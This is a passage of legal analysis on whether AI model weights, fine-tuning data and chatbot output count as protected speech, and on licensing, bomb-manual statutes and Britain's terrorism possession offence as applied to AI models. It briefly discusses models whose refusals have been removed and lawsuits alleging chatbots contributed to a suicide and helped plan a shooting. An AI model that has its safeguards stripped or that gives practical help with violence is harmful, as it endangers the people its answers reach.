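A threshold low enough to cover Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, would also cover many ordinary models. Testing what models can do, instead of counting operations, would not help much, because Model C may be no more capable than the public model its seller started with, and the ability to write a convincing fraudulent email is common. Of the four models, Model A, the general model whose developer tried to prevent misuse, is the most likely to need a licence. These thresholds make more sense for catastrophic risks, such as help with a pandemic weapon, where the most capable models are the main worry.

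A control list can also define an item by its intended purpose. The Munitions List covered body armour "specifically designed, modified or equipped for military use", and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, takes a similar approach to intrusion software. An entry for models specially trained for fraud would cover both C and D, since they are the same file. D's researcher would apply for a licence and wait, while C's seller would export the model without one. A prosecutor could then charge the seller without proving that any customer had committed a crime.

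### Approval before release

Some lawmakers want to require approval for release within the United States as well. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill was not law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme of this kind, which they compare to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it does, they argue, a licensing system with proper procedures would probably survive as an "administrative prior restraint". They are less confident that courts would let the government make AI research secret, because it would then have to meet the demanding standard from the Pentagon Papers case. They add that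 Congress would have to pass a new law, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

The Supreme Court set out the procedures for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly. Later decisions relaxed these requirements for licences that do not depend on content, but officials must still follow clear standards and applicants must still have access to a court.

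Under the encryption rules of the 1990s, officials could cite "national security and foreign policy interests" to justify almost any refusal. The rules set no deadline once an application reached the President, and a rejected applicant apparently had no right to go to court. In 1996, the judge in Bernstein's case held that the State Department's version of the rules was an unlawful prior restraint, and in 1997 ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's version.

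A bill on model releases could avoid these faults by saying which dangers justify a refusal, setting a deadline and letting developers appeal to a court. The deadline is hard to set because testers may need months to find out what a model can do, and if time runs out and the developer publishes the weights, nobody can get them back. A longer deadline would be safer, but a court that treated weights as speech might not allow it. If weights are not speech, as Mark and Scher and Rozenshtein argue, the *Freedman* requirements would not apply, although a developer could still claim a right to fair treatment under the due process clause.

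An informal request like the NSA's has no deadline, published standard or route to a court. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution, and a major distributor stopped selling the books. The Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. To use that precedent against the NSA, a company would have to show that the request carried a threat. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI, at least, is unlikely to challenge such a request.

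## Whether code, model weights and model output count as speech

The *Freedman* rules on licensing protect a model's publisher only if the First Amendment covers the model. Courts first considered coverage in cases about computer code. Their rulings conflict in places, and extending them to model weights, which people don't write and can't read, takes some guesswork.

### Three early rulings on code

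Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered whether code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed the three decisions, which lawyers often cite for the idea that code is always speech, and found "a more complicated landscape".

Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the encryption licensing rules, won two to one in the Ninth Circuit in 1999. The majority held that encryption source code was expression as cryptographers used it, based on evidence that they wrote it to state hypotheses exactly and to let colleagues check their work. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs, because nobody had shown them that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics also showed it to each other. Because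 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision and never reheard the case, *Bernstein* binds no court, though judges still discuss its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, without asking how anyone had used the code at issue. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. They recognised that code also makes computers do things, but thought this affected only the level of scrutiny. They chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio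 and Tennessee.

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a statute against trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit distinguished between recipients of code. It held that instructions sent to a computer are never speech, and that a program given to an ordinary user may or may not be. The First Amendment covers code that one programmer shares with another, including object code, because a skilled person can get information from it. Corley still lost, because the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute on the ground that it regulated the program for what it could make a computer do. The ruling is still good law in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

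### The printable-gun case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. They argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

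On 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Judge Krause, writing for the court, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court cannot assume it does, because all code is functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the amendment.

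Krause thought *Junger*'s comparison with music failed because a score has no purely functional use. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. She thought navigational charts were a closer parallel. They convey information, but courts have treated them as technical tools, like a compass and unlike a guidebook on mushrooms.

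A court in the Third Circuit must now consider five things about the code:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause did not rank these factors or explain what happens when they point in different directions.

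In the opinion, Krause wrote that laws against distributing "destructive viruses or ransomware" (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) are "not per se unconstitutional" for infringing coders' freedom of expression. The remark is relevant to prosecuting the seller of Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, but it is an illustration and not a ruling, since the case involved no such software. Its support for a prosecutor is also limited, because a law that is not automatically unconstitutional can still be unconstitutional for some other reason, or when a state applies it to a particular person.

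Defense Distributed lost on the narrow ground that its complaint lacked detail. The complaint listed many types of file without explaining which ones could program a printer or what any of them conveyed to a reader. Some were plainly lawful, such as text files about federal gun statutes. The company alleged that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but the judges rejected this as a conclusion without supporting facts. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add facts, and they declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech or whether New Jersey may ban them, and a publisher that explains its files properly could still win.

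Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue for the company that courts should first accept that the First Amendment applies, and consider function only when they ask whether the government can justify the restriction. They point out that the Supreme Court treats incitement and threats as speech despite their practical effects, and asks when a government may punish them. They also object that a publisher of unfamiliar technology must now supply something like expert testimony in its first court filing. According to the petition, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks after the Third Circuit announced them.

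The conflict with *Junger* may be less clear than the petition describes. The two courts use different tests, but each might have decided the other's case the same way. Junger wrote his programs to show people how computers work, and he could probably have satisfied all five factors.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. In September the justices asked for a response, and the state filed one on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) listed no decision as of 2 December. The request for a response suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look, but the Court asks for responses in many cases it later declines. The petition also raises a dispute about whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could take the case without addressing code.

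### Weights, training data and papers

Several of the Third Circuit's factors count against treating a file of weights as speech. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and in one respect they are further from speech than either, because a person writes the source code from which a computer produces object code, but training sets the weights automatically. *Corley* counted object code as speech because a skilled programmer can understand it, but nobody can read weights that way. Most people who download weights want to run the model. Rozenshtein's conclusion that there is no general right to distribute weights fits the Third Circuit's approach, although his article came out two years earlier. Because he rejects only a general right, a publisher with unusual facts could still have a claim.

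Model D's researcher has such facts, and could tell a court about the accompanying paper, the intended readers and the experiments that need the weights. Scientists examine weights with software, alter them and repeat each other's experiments on them, much as Bernstein's colleagues tested his code, and no written description of a model is as exact as the file. Model C's seller could say only that the customers want the product to work. Because the factors include purpose, audience and use, a court could find that the First Amendment covers D but not C, even though the two files are identical.

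That distinction weakens if the researcher posts D where anyone can download it. Most people who download it may only run it, and the court would have to decide whose use counts. Krause's test concerns the particular use that a law burdens. A law that banned public posting but let the researcher share the weights with verified defenders would still allow most of the scientific communication, so the researcher would have less to object to.

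A publisher could also argue that weights do nothing by themselves. Defense Distributed argued this about its files, saying that they "do not self-execute" and calling them "mere information stores". The Third Circuit did not say whether that would make a difference. The argument seems weak for weights, because object code also does nothing until a computer runs it.

The Supreme Court has long refused to treat conduct as speech merely because a person intends to express an idea by it, and Krause quoted that rule. Model B's publisher might say that removing a model's refusals is a protest against corporate censorship, and some people who do this probably mean it sincerely. Under that rule, sincere intent alone would not make it speech. The publisher could also make the same protest in a blog post without releasing anything.

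Fine-tuning data is much easier to classify when it consists of questions and answers in ordinary language. A person can read it and learn from it, so the First Amendment almost certainly covers it, even if the answers describe crimes. To restrict it, the government would need the same justification as for any other dangerous text. (Some training data, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess whatever anyone does with it.) A legislature could avoid this problem by regulating the training instead. A ban on training a model to defraud people would leave everyone free to publish and read the examples. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about an illegally recorded telephone call, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished disclosing the contents of the recording from using them.

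A paper that describes how someone made the model is the simplest case. One person writes it for others to read, and all five factors favour coverage. A government that wanted to suppress it would need arguments like those in the hydrogen bomb case. Such papers limit what a restriction on weights can achieve, because a capable reader may be able to rebuild Model D from a sufficiently detailed one. The restriction would still stop people who can run a model but can't make one, who are probably the larger group.

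### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The five factors help little with a model's answers, most of which are in ordinary words. The First Amendment would plainly cover the same words if a person had written them, but the hard question is whether a model's answer is anyone's speech.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and barred all of Garcia's claims.

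Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The companies had compared the chatbot to video game characters and people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway answered that they had not shown how the chatbot was similar to either. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same.

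She took some guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm programmed to remove a particular opinion carries out the company's own choice. But Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which posts those are. Conway thought the chatbot was more like the second case.

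The ruling partly favored the companies on free speech. Conway accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. She also allowed the product liability claims only so far as they arose from the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, and not from ideas expressed in it.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the speech ruling clearly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech means. It also criticises the companies' defence, which relied on listeners' rights and so avoided saying who had published the chatbot's words. This may have helped them, since a company that admits to being the publisher finds it harder to deny responsibility in a defamation case. But they also gave up some of their best arguments and had to defend a listener's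 right to receive messages that had allegedly contributed to the listener's death.

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the request (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Conway's ruling is therefore only one district judge's provisional view.

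Courts had still given no definitive guidance by July 2026, as Navaroli (2026) wrote in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*. The next ruling may come in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot rely on the First Amendment (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her case is closer than Garcia's to the problem of dangerous instructions, because it concerns practical help with a crime.

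### The dispute over model output

Several scholars argue that model output is not speech because no person with rights chose the words. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that when a model produces text, nobody who holds First Amendment rights is communicating. He adds that full protection for output would put some safety laws at risk, because those laws can work only by limiting what models may tell people.

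Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a test called "speech certainty". As Navaroli summarises it, people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it. A developer trains a chatbot by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce errors, and cannot know what the chatbot will tell each user. On this view, the chatbot's answers are not the developer's speech. The same reasoning would apply to spam filters and many other systems.

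The test works best against a developer. It is much less convincing against a user who asks a model for a draft, reads it and publishes it, because that user knows what the draft says.

In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison also argue that models have no intentions and so do not speak. They reject the claim that listeners have a First Amendment right to receive model output, arguing that users cannot have such a right if the output is not speech.

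*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues for protecting model output as speech, without claiming that models have rights. A model's output may reflect its developers' choices, but the paper puts more weight on the rights of users, who read the output and use it to create speech of their own. The Supreme Court protected listeners in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any.

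*Lamont* counters the claim that listeners have rights only when the speaker does. It does not fully counter the argument made by Atkinson and his co-authors, because humans wrote the propaganda in that case. Their opponents can quote a later case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", without mentioning intention. But Krause pointed out that this sentence was not part of the holding and refused to apply it to all information.

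The most persuasive argument for First Amendment coverage is that without it, governments might control what AI models say. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in *Garcia*, warns that a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise would rather treat output as speech than let officials decide which answers a model may give. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, thinks the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling on violent video games already provides the protection new media need.

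Political censorship of chatbots is a real danger, but courts could guard against it without treating every answer as protected speech. In *Sorrell*, the Court assumed that data about doctors' prescriptions was a mere commodity, but still struck down a law restricting the sale of that data because the law discriminated by viewpoint and the state was trying to suppress marketing it disliked. A ban on chatbots that criticise the government would have the same fault. Opponents of free-speech coverage for chatbot output can therefore still reject political censorship, but their position would leave users with less protection against restrictions that are merely clumsy or excessive.

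Other legal systems can more easily separate the question of whether words count as speech from the question of who is responsible for them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results. According to Navaroli, the court reasoned that the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

### Function and ideas

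Corley lost even though the First Amendment covered the code he published, because the statute targeted what the program did. The outcome for a model also depends heavily on whether a law restricts a function or an idea.

The legal question is simplest for a model trained to write ransomware. The programs it produces run on a victim's computer, and neither the user nor the victim has to understand them. A law against distributing such models would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, because its purpose is to prevent damage to computers and not to keep anyone from learning an idea. The law might need an exception for people who defend computer systems.

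Instructions are harder to classify. In a case about software that told customers when to trade, the Second Circuit denied protection because the software was designed to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Blackman and Flores quote this as the proper dividing line. However, someone who asks a model how to commit a crime has to read the answer, judge it and decide whether to act. When a model explains a method to a person, its function is to convey information, so function and content are hard to separate.

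The case for strict scrutiny is strongest when a law bans a model because of what it can explain to people, since the ban then depends on the content of the explanation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended its ban on helping terrorist groups as a regulation of conduct. The challengers wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny because the challengers would have broken the law by communicating a message. But it upheld the ban, partly out of deference to the government on national security. A restriction on models that teach people to make weapons capable of mass killing might survive for similar reasons, but one on models that discuss drug use or lock-picking would be much harder to defend.

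Fraud is an intermediate case. A deceptive email works only if the victim reads and believes it, so it acts through someone's mind. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and a state can punish the sender fairly easily. Punishing the model's publisher is harder, because a company might use the same model to write sample emails for training its staff.

The wording of a law matters even when the law targets a function. New Jersey's phrase "may be used" survived a vagueness challenge because the statute applies only to certain digital files, which a court can test for one capability. The same phrase in a law about models would be far too broad, because almost any capable model may be used to write a fraudulent email. The law would cover a general model like A as well as C.

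Minnesota's new law against "nudification" technology, which alters pictures of people to remove their clothes, already raises this problem. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis show little sympathy for xAI or nudification apps, but their site describes the law as badly drafted, "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional.

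## Crimes of teaching and possessing: bomb manuals

A legislature that cannot ban a text can still punish people for what they do with it. The United States makes it a crime to teach bomb-making with the aim of causing a violent crime, or to teach it to someone the teacher knows is planning violence. Britain also punishes people for possessing the instructions. Both laws are older than today's AI models, but prosecutors could try to use either against someone who releases or downloads one.

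### *The Anarchist Cookbook*

William Powell wrote *The Anarchist Cookbook* as a teenager angry about the Vietnam War, and a commercial publisher brought it out in 1971. It covers explosives, weapons, drugs and sabotage. Powell took much of the material from military manuals in the New York Public Library.

The FBI looked into the book, but the government never banned it or prosecuted Powell or the publisher. No federal statute made it a crime simply to publish such instructions. The Supreme Court had decided *Brandenburg* two years earlier, so the government could not easily punish the book's calls for revolution. A ban on the instructions would also have raised awkward questions about the army manuals they came from.

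Powell later regretted the book and wanted it out of print, but the publisher owned the copyright and kept selling it. By the 1990s people had put copies and imitations online. *Providing the Recipe for Destruction* (Bakken 2000) describes a neo-Nazi website that offered several such manuals for download. Some sites that carried another manual warned readers not to try anything in it, partly because many of the instructions did not work.

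Bakken argues that the First Amendment does not protect this material. In support, Bakken quotes Justice William Douglas, usually a strong defender of free speech, who wrote in 1951 that "the teaching of methods of terror" should be "beyond the pale". But Douglas was describing people who train others for violence, and most of the later argument was about whether someone who only publishes instructions should be treated the same way.

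### The Justice Department's study

In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Within hours someone had posted directions for a similar bomb online, according to a news article that a Justice Department official cited to the Senate. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to punish anyone who distributed bomb-making information intending it to be used for a crime, or knowing that it probably would be. The Senate approved the proposal unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the 1996 terrorism act. Congress instead told the Attorney General to study how easily people could get such material, whether terrorists used it, what existing law covered and how far the First Amendment protected it.

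The US Department of Justice (1997) found that bomb-making instructions were widely available. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some were guides for farmers, engineers or soldiers. One bombing suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had worked from an article in *Reader's Digest*.

Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that came from the internet. People connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had manuals copied from American books, and members of a Minnesota anti-tax group had learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet. The department considered this strong circumstantial evidence that offenders used the instructions.

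It conceded that it had no data on whether the manuals caused more bombings. Bombings had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but nobody had checked how much of the rise was due to easier access to instructions. Counting manuals found with offenders can't answer that question, because someone who has already decided to build a bomb will look for instructions, and the count leaves out readers who never build anything. Trials of AI models avoid this problem by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't.

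The department also found gaps in existing law. A person who gives instructions hoping to help a crime is guilty of aiding and abetting only if somebody then commits it. A person who knows that the recipient is planning an attack, but doesn't care what happens, usually lacks the purpose that aiding and abetting requires.

The department thought the First Amendment almost certainly barred the government from banning bomb manuals outright, because the same information was in encyclopedias and government publications that nobody wanted to suppress. It thought the government could still punish someone who gave the information to a particular person as part of a crime, just as it can punish a lookout at a burglary even though he conveys true information.

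A harder case was someone who publishes instructions to the general public, hoping that unknown readers will use them to commit crimes. The department thought the government could punish that person, but admitted that few court decisions addressed the question. It insisted that "intent" must mean an actual purpose. Every publisher of an explosives handbook can foresee that some reader will misuse it, so a jury must not infer intent from foresight alone.

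Feinstein's wording also needed changing because it applied only if the teacher knew that a crime would happen. A teacher can seldom be practically certain of that, since even a customer who announces a bombing may not go through with it. The department suggested requiring knowledge of what the customer presently intended instead. Awareness of a high probability that the customer intended a crime would then be enough.

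### The two limbs of 842(p)

Congress enacted a version of this draft in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* reports that passage took three Congresses, partly because of First Amendment concerns. The statute covers only federal crimes of violence, whereas the department's draft would have covered information for any federal crime and many state ones.

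The prosecution must prove three things:

- The defendant taught or demonstrated how to make or use a weapon, or distributed information about making or using it. Any means of distribution counts, and so does partial information.
- The weapon was an explosive, a "destructive device" such as a bomb or grenade, or a weapon of mass destruction, which includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons.
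- The defendant had one of two mental states. Under the intent limb, he wanted someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. Under the knowledge limb, he gave it to a person, knowing that this person intended to use it for such a crime.

A person can be guilty even if nobody carries out an attack and the information is not secret. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the statutory text published by TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement data.

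### What proof looks like

Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, hosted a website that carried bomb-making instructions written by someone else. He pleaded guilty under the part of the law that requires intent, and in 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The political material around the instructions was the obvious evidence of what he wanted readers to do with them, but his plea meant that no jury had to decide whether it proved his intent.

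Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had been to prison for firebombing a university laboratory, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003. A listener asked how he had made his device, and he explained. In 2006 a federal judge's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* let the charge, which required proof of intent, go to trial. The jury could not reach a verdict, and Coronado later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. A speaker who answers a question about his own past may want to inspire imitators or may simply be talking about himself, and he can use the same words either way.

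Christopher Arthur's case shows how much easier the knowledge limb can be to prove with the right evidence. Arthur's company sold videos and manuals on resisting a tyrannical government. In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of his customers, the FBI searched the customer's home and found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described. But prosecutors did not charge Arthur over the manuals. To convict him for selling them, they would have needed to prove that he wanted the buyers to commit violent crimes or knew of this buyer's plans, and one manual said that its publisher did not advocate using the knowledge "to hurt the innocent".

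Instead the FBI sent an informant, known as Buckshot, who paid for in-person training. Buckshot said that federal agents had been to his house and would probably return, and he wanted to be ready. Arthur then spent three hours explaining how to fortify the house with explosives. The jury heard a recording and took two hours to convict him of the teaching and eight weapons offences. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in total, including the maximum of 20 for the teaching.

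In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction 2–1. In *United States v. Arthur*, Agee (2025) held that the knowledge limb mostly covers "speech integral to criminal conduct", which the First Amendment does not protect. He compared teaching a would-be bomber to handing him the explosives. He also wrote that without the teaching the other person would lack the means to commit the crime. That is doubtful, because the Justice Department had reported that anyone could find such instructions. The comparison with aiding and abetting is more convincing, because a getaway driver helps with a robbery even if the robber could have escaped without him.

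The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) quotes much of the dissent by Judge Roger Gregory, who would have struck down the knowledge provision because it makes a speaker's guilt depend on what a listener intends. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a speaker who ignores warning signs could be convicted. Gregory imagined a professor who is due to lecture on combustion and receives a letter from someone with violent plans. Agee answered that if knowledge were easy to prove, there would have been more cases in the statute's 26 years, and this was one of the first. That answer is weak because prosecutors may have had other reasons for not using the statute.

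The Justice Department had given the better reply in 1997. The knowledge limb only stops the speaker from dealing with one dangerous person, so the professor can turn the letter-writer away and still give the lecture. But someone who publishes a file online for anyone to download can't turn away a particular reader.

Five weeks later, another panel of the same court overturned the convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, who had urged followers after the September 11 attacks to get combat training abroad and help fight in Afghanistan. Wynn (2026), in *United States v. Al-Timimi*, treated his words as protected because they neither urged a concrete criminal plan nor gave practical help with any particular crime. Under the two rulings, the Fourth Circuit protects urging others to go to war but not teaching bomb-making to someone who has announced an attack.

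### Volokh's hard cases

Arthur's lesson to Buckshot falls within the first kind of speech that Volokh would let governments restrict, because Arthur gave it to one person who had told him what it was for. Publishing instructions to the world is a harder case, and Volokh doubts that a speaker's intent is a good way to separate lawful from criminal publication. A manual is equally useful to a bomber whether its publisher hopes for crimes or only for sales. Jurors also have to guess at the publisher's purpose, and they may be more likely to find a bad one if they dislike the publisher's politics.

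A campaigner against drug laws might explain how growers avoid detection, or an opponent of surveillance might explain how to defeat it. Either might be glad if readers broke a law the speaker considers unjust, and either might be making a serious political argument. Section 842(p) avoids most of these cases because it covers only weapons and violent crimes, where few people would defend the result the speaker wants. A similar statute covering all crimes could make such speech illegal.

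### Does releasing a model distribute information?

Suppose someone trained Model C for only one crime, bombing. The statute first requires that the defendant taught or distributed information about weapons. A publisher of the model's weights could object that instructions appear only when a user asks for them. But sending someone a compressed or encrypted manual would surely count as distributing its contents.

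The objection is stronger if the model composes an answer that was not in its training data, because it is less clear that the publisher distributed information that nobody had written down. Criminal courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a statute's wording in the defendant's favour. But Congress covered information distributed "by any means" and "in whole or in part", and a model trained on bomb-making examples was made to pass on what they contain. A court would probably find that releasing the model satisfies this requirement.

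The same reading might cover Model A, the general model, because it has learned a good deal of chemistry. A chemistry textbook also contains partial information about explosives, but its publisher commits no crime because he has no criminal purpose and doesn't know of any particular reader's plans. For models too, liability has to depend mostly on the supplier's mental state.

A general release can hardly satisfy the knowledge limb. Agee read the limb as covering information directed at some specified person, "rather than just sent out into the ether", and added that the defendant must have the knowledge when he distributes it. Someone who sends a book to ten people commits no crime if one of them later reveals a violent plan. The publisher who uploads Model B or D may be sure that some downloader will misuse it, but knowing that about an unknown person is not enough.

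The intent limb can apply to a general release because it does not mention a recipient. Agee said the government had "a good point" in calling it the better fit for broad publication, though he did not need to decide. Model D's researcher, who wants to help defenders, would not be guilty. Neither would B's publisher, unless messages or other evidence revealed a violent purpose. C's seller may deny any such purpose, but the Justice Department listed evidence that could defeat the denial: a text that states its criminal purpose, marketing aimed at criminals, and a business that prospers only if customers commit crimes. Advertisements in a forum for would-be bombers would be strong evidence, as would technical support for a customer who described his target. A seller who went on helping that customer might also satisfy the knowledge limb.

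A company that keeps its model on its own servers is in a different position, because it sends out information every time the model answers. The company can say that nobody there knew about a user's plan for an attack if no employee saw the conversation. But if a safety team reads it and leaves the account open, the company sends any later answers after learning of the plan. Agee's point about timing, which protects someone who released weights before learning of a plan, would then no longer help the company. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a company distributes information when its software replies automatically.

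None of this reaches a model for fraud, ransomware or abuse images, because section 842(p) covers only weapons.

### Possession in Britain

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online and has carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant planned anything. A reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence, and if the defendant produces some evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it.

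The courts have narrowed the offence somewhat. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the material must offer practical help, so propaganda that merely encourages terrorism is outside section 58. In *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), the House of Lords added that section 58 does not cover information with everyday uses, such as a London street atlas, even if a terrorist would find it useful. But the Lords interpreted the defence of reasonable excuse strictly. G, a mentally ill prisoner, said he had collected material about explosives to annoy prison staff, and the Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, even if it was true.

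British courts convict people for owning Powell's book. In 2021 a jury convicted Ben John, a white supremacist student, of possessing a copy. The judge suspended his sentence and told him to read Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, but the Court of Appeal sent him to prison for two years.

Civil-liberties groups such as Liberty object that the law punishes people for what they read, and that a curious teenager has to justify himself to a court. The objection gets some support from *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, a report by Jonathan Hall (2025), the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government. It describes a study of 24 terrorism cases whose defendants had diagnosed or declared autism. The most common charges, brought in 14 of the cases, were for possessing or spreading documents. At least half of the 24 defendants said that an obsession with weapons and explosives, rather than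 an ideology, had drawn them in. Some may have said so to get a lighter sentence, but courts have little need to find out who was telling the truth when the law ignores purpose.

The case for section 58 is that it lets the police act before an attack. Hall accepts that some people convicted of terrorism offences would never have attacked anyone, but defends the offences as a way to manage risk. A possession offence can prevent violence only if someone discovers the material in time, and in the Southport case no one did. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, murdered three girls at a dance class. He pleaded guilty to the murders, to making a poison and, under section 58, to possessing an al-Qaeda training manual. Officials had received three earlier warnings about him through Prevent, the government's programme against radicalisation, but the police found the manual only when they searched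 his home after the attack.

German law is closer to the intent part of the American law. Section 130a of the Criminal Code sets a prison term of up to three years for publishing instructions for certain serious crimes in order to encourage others to commit them. Section 91 covers instructions for serious acts of violence against the state and, in some circumstances, also punishes a person who obtains them to prepare such an act. Neither section requires the publisher to know a particular reader's plans.

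### Hall on generative AI

Section 58 was written for documents, and AI models may make it less useful. Hall suggests that people who can ask a chatbot will have less reason to keep a manual, so prosecutions could decline. A user who saves a bomb-making answer possesses a record of it, but it is less clear that someone who has only downloaded a model possesses one. The street-atlas ruling should protect people with general models, which have many everyday uses. Knowingly keeping a model trained on little besides attack methods looks much more like keeping a manual.

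In 2025 Hall thought that the safeguards on leading models and the risk of leaving an online trail might deter terrorists from using them. Models with their refusals removed weaken both deterrents, because a user can run them at home.

Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but not legally responsible for it. He therefore considers which people could be held responsible at each stage of making and using a model. He thinks those who supply computing power or build general models are, like a knife manufacturer, too remote from any attack. He says the same of people who remove a model's safeguards, unless they do it specifically to produce terrorist material. He thinks prosecution might be justified for those who supply training data tailored to terrorism or build models designed to generate terrorist content. On this approach, the makers of Models A and B would usually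 escape prosecution, but the makers of a terrorist version of Model C would not.

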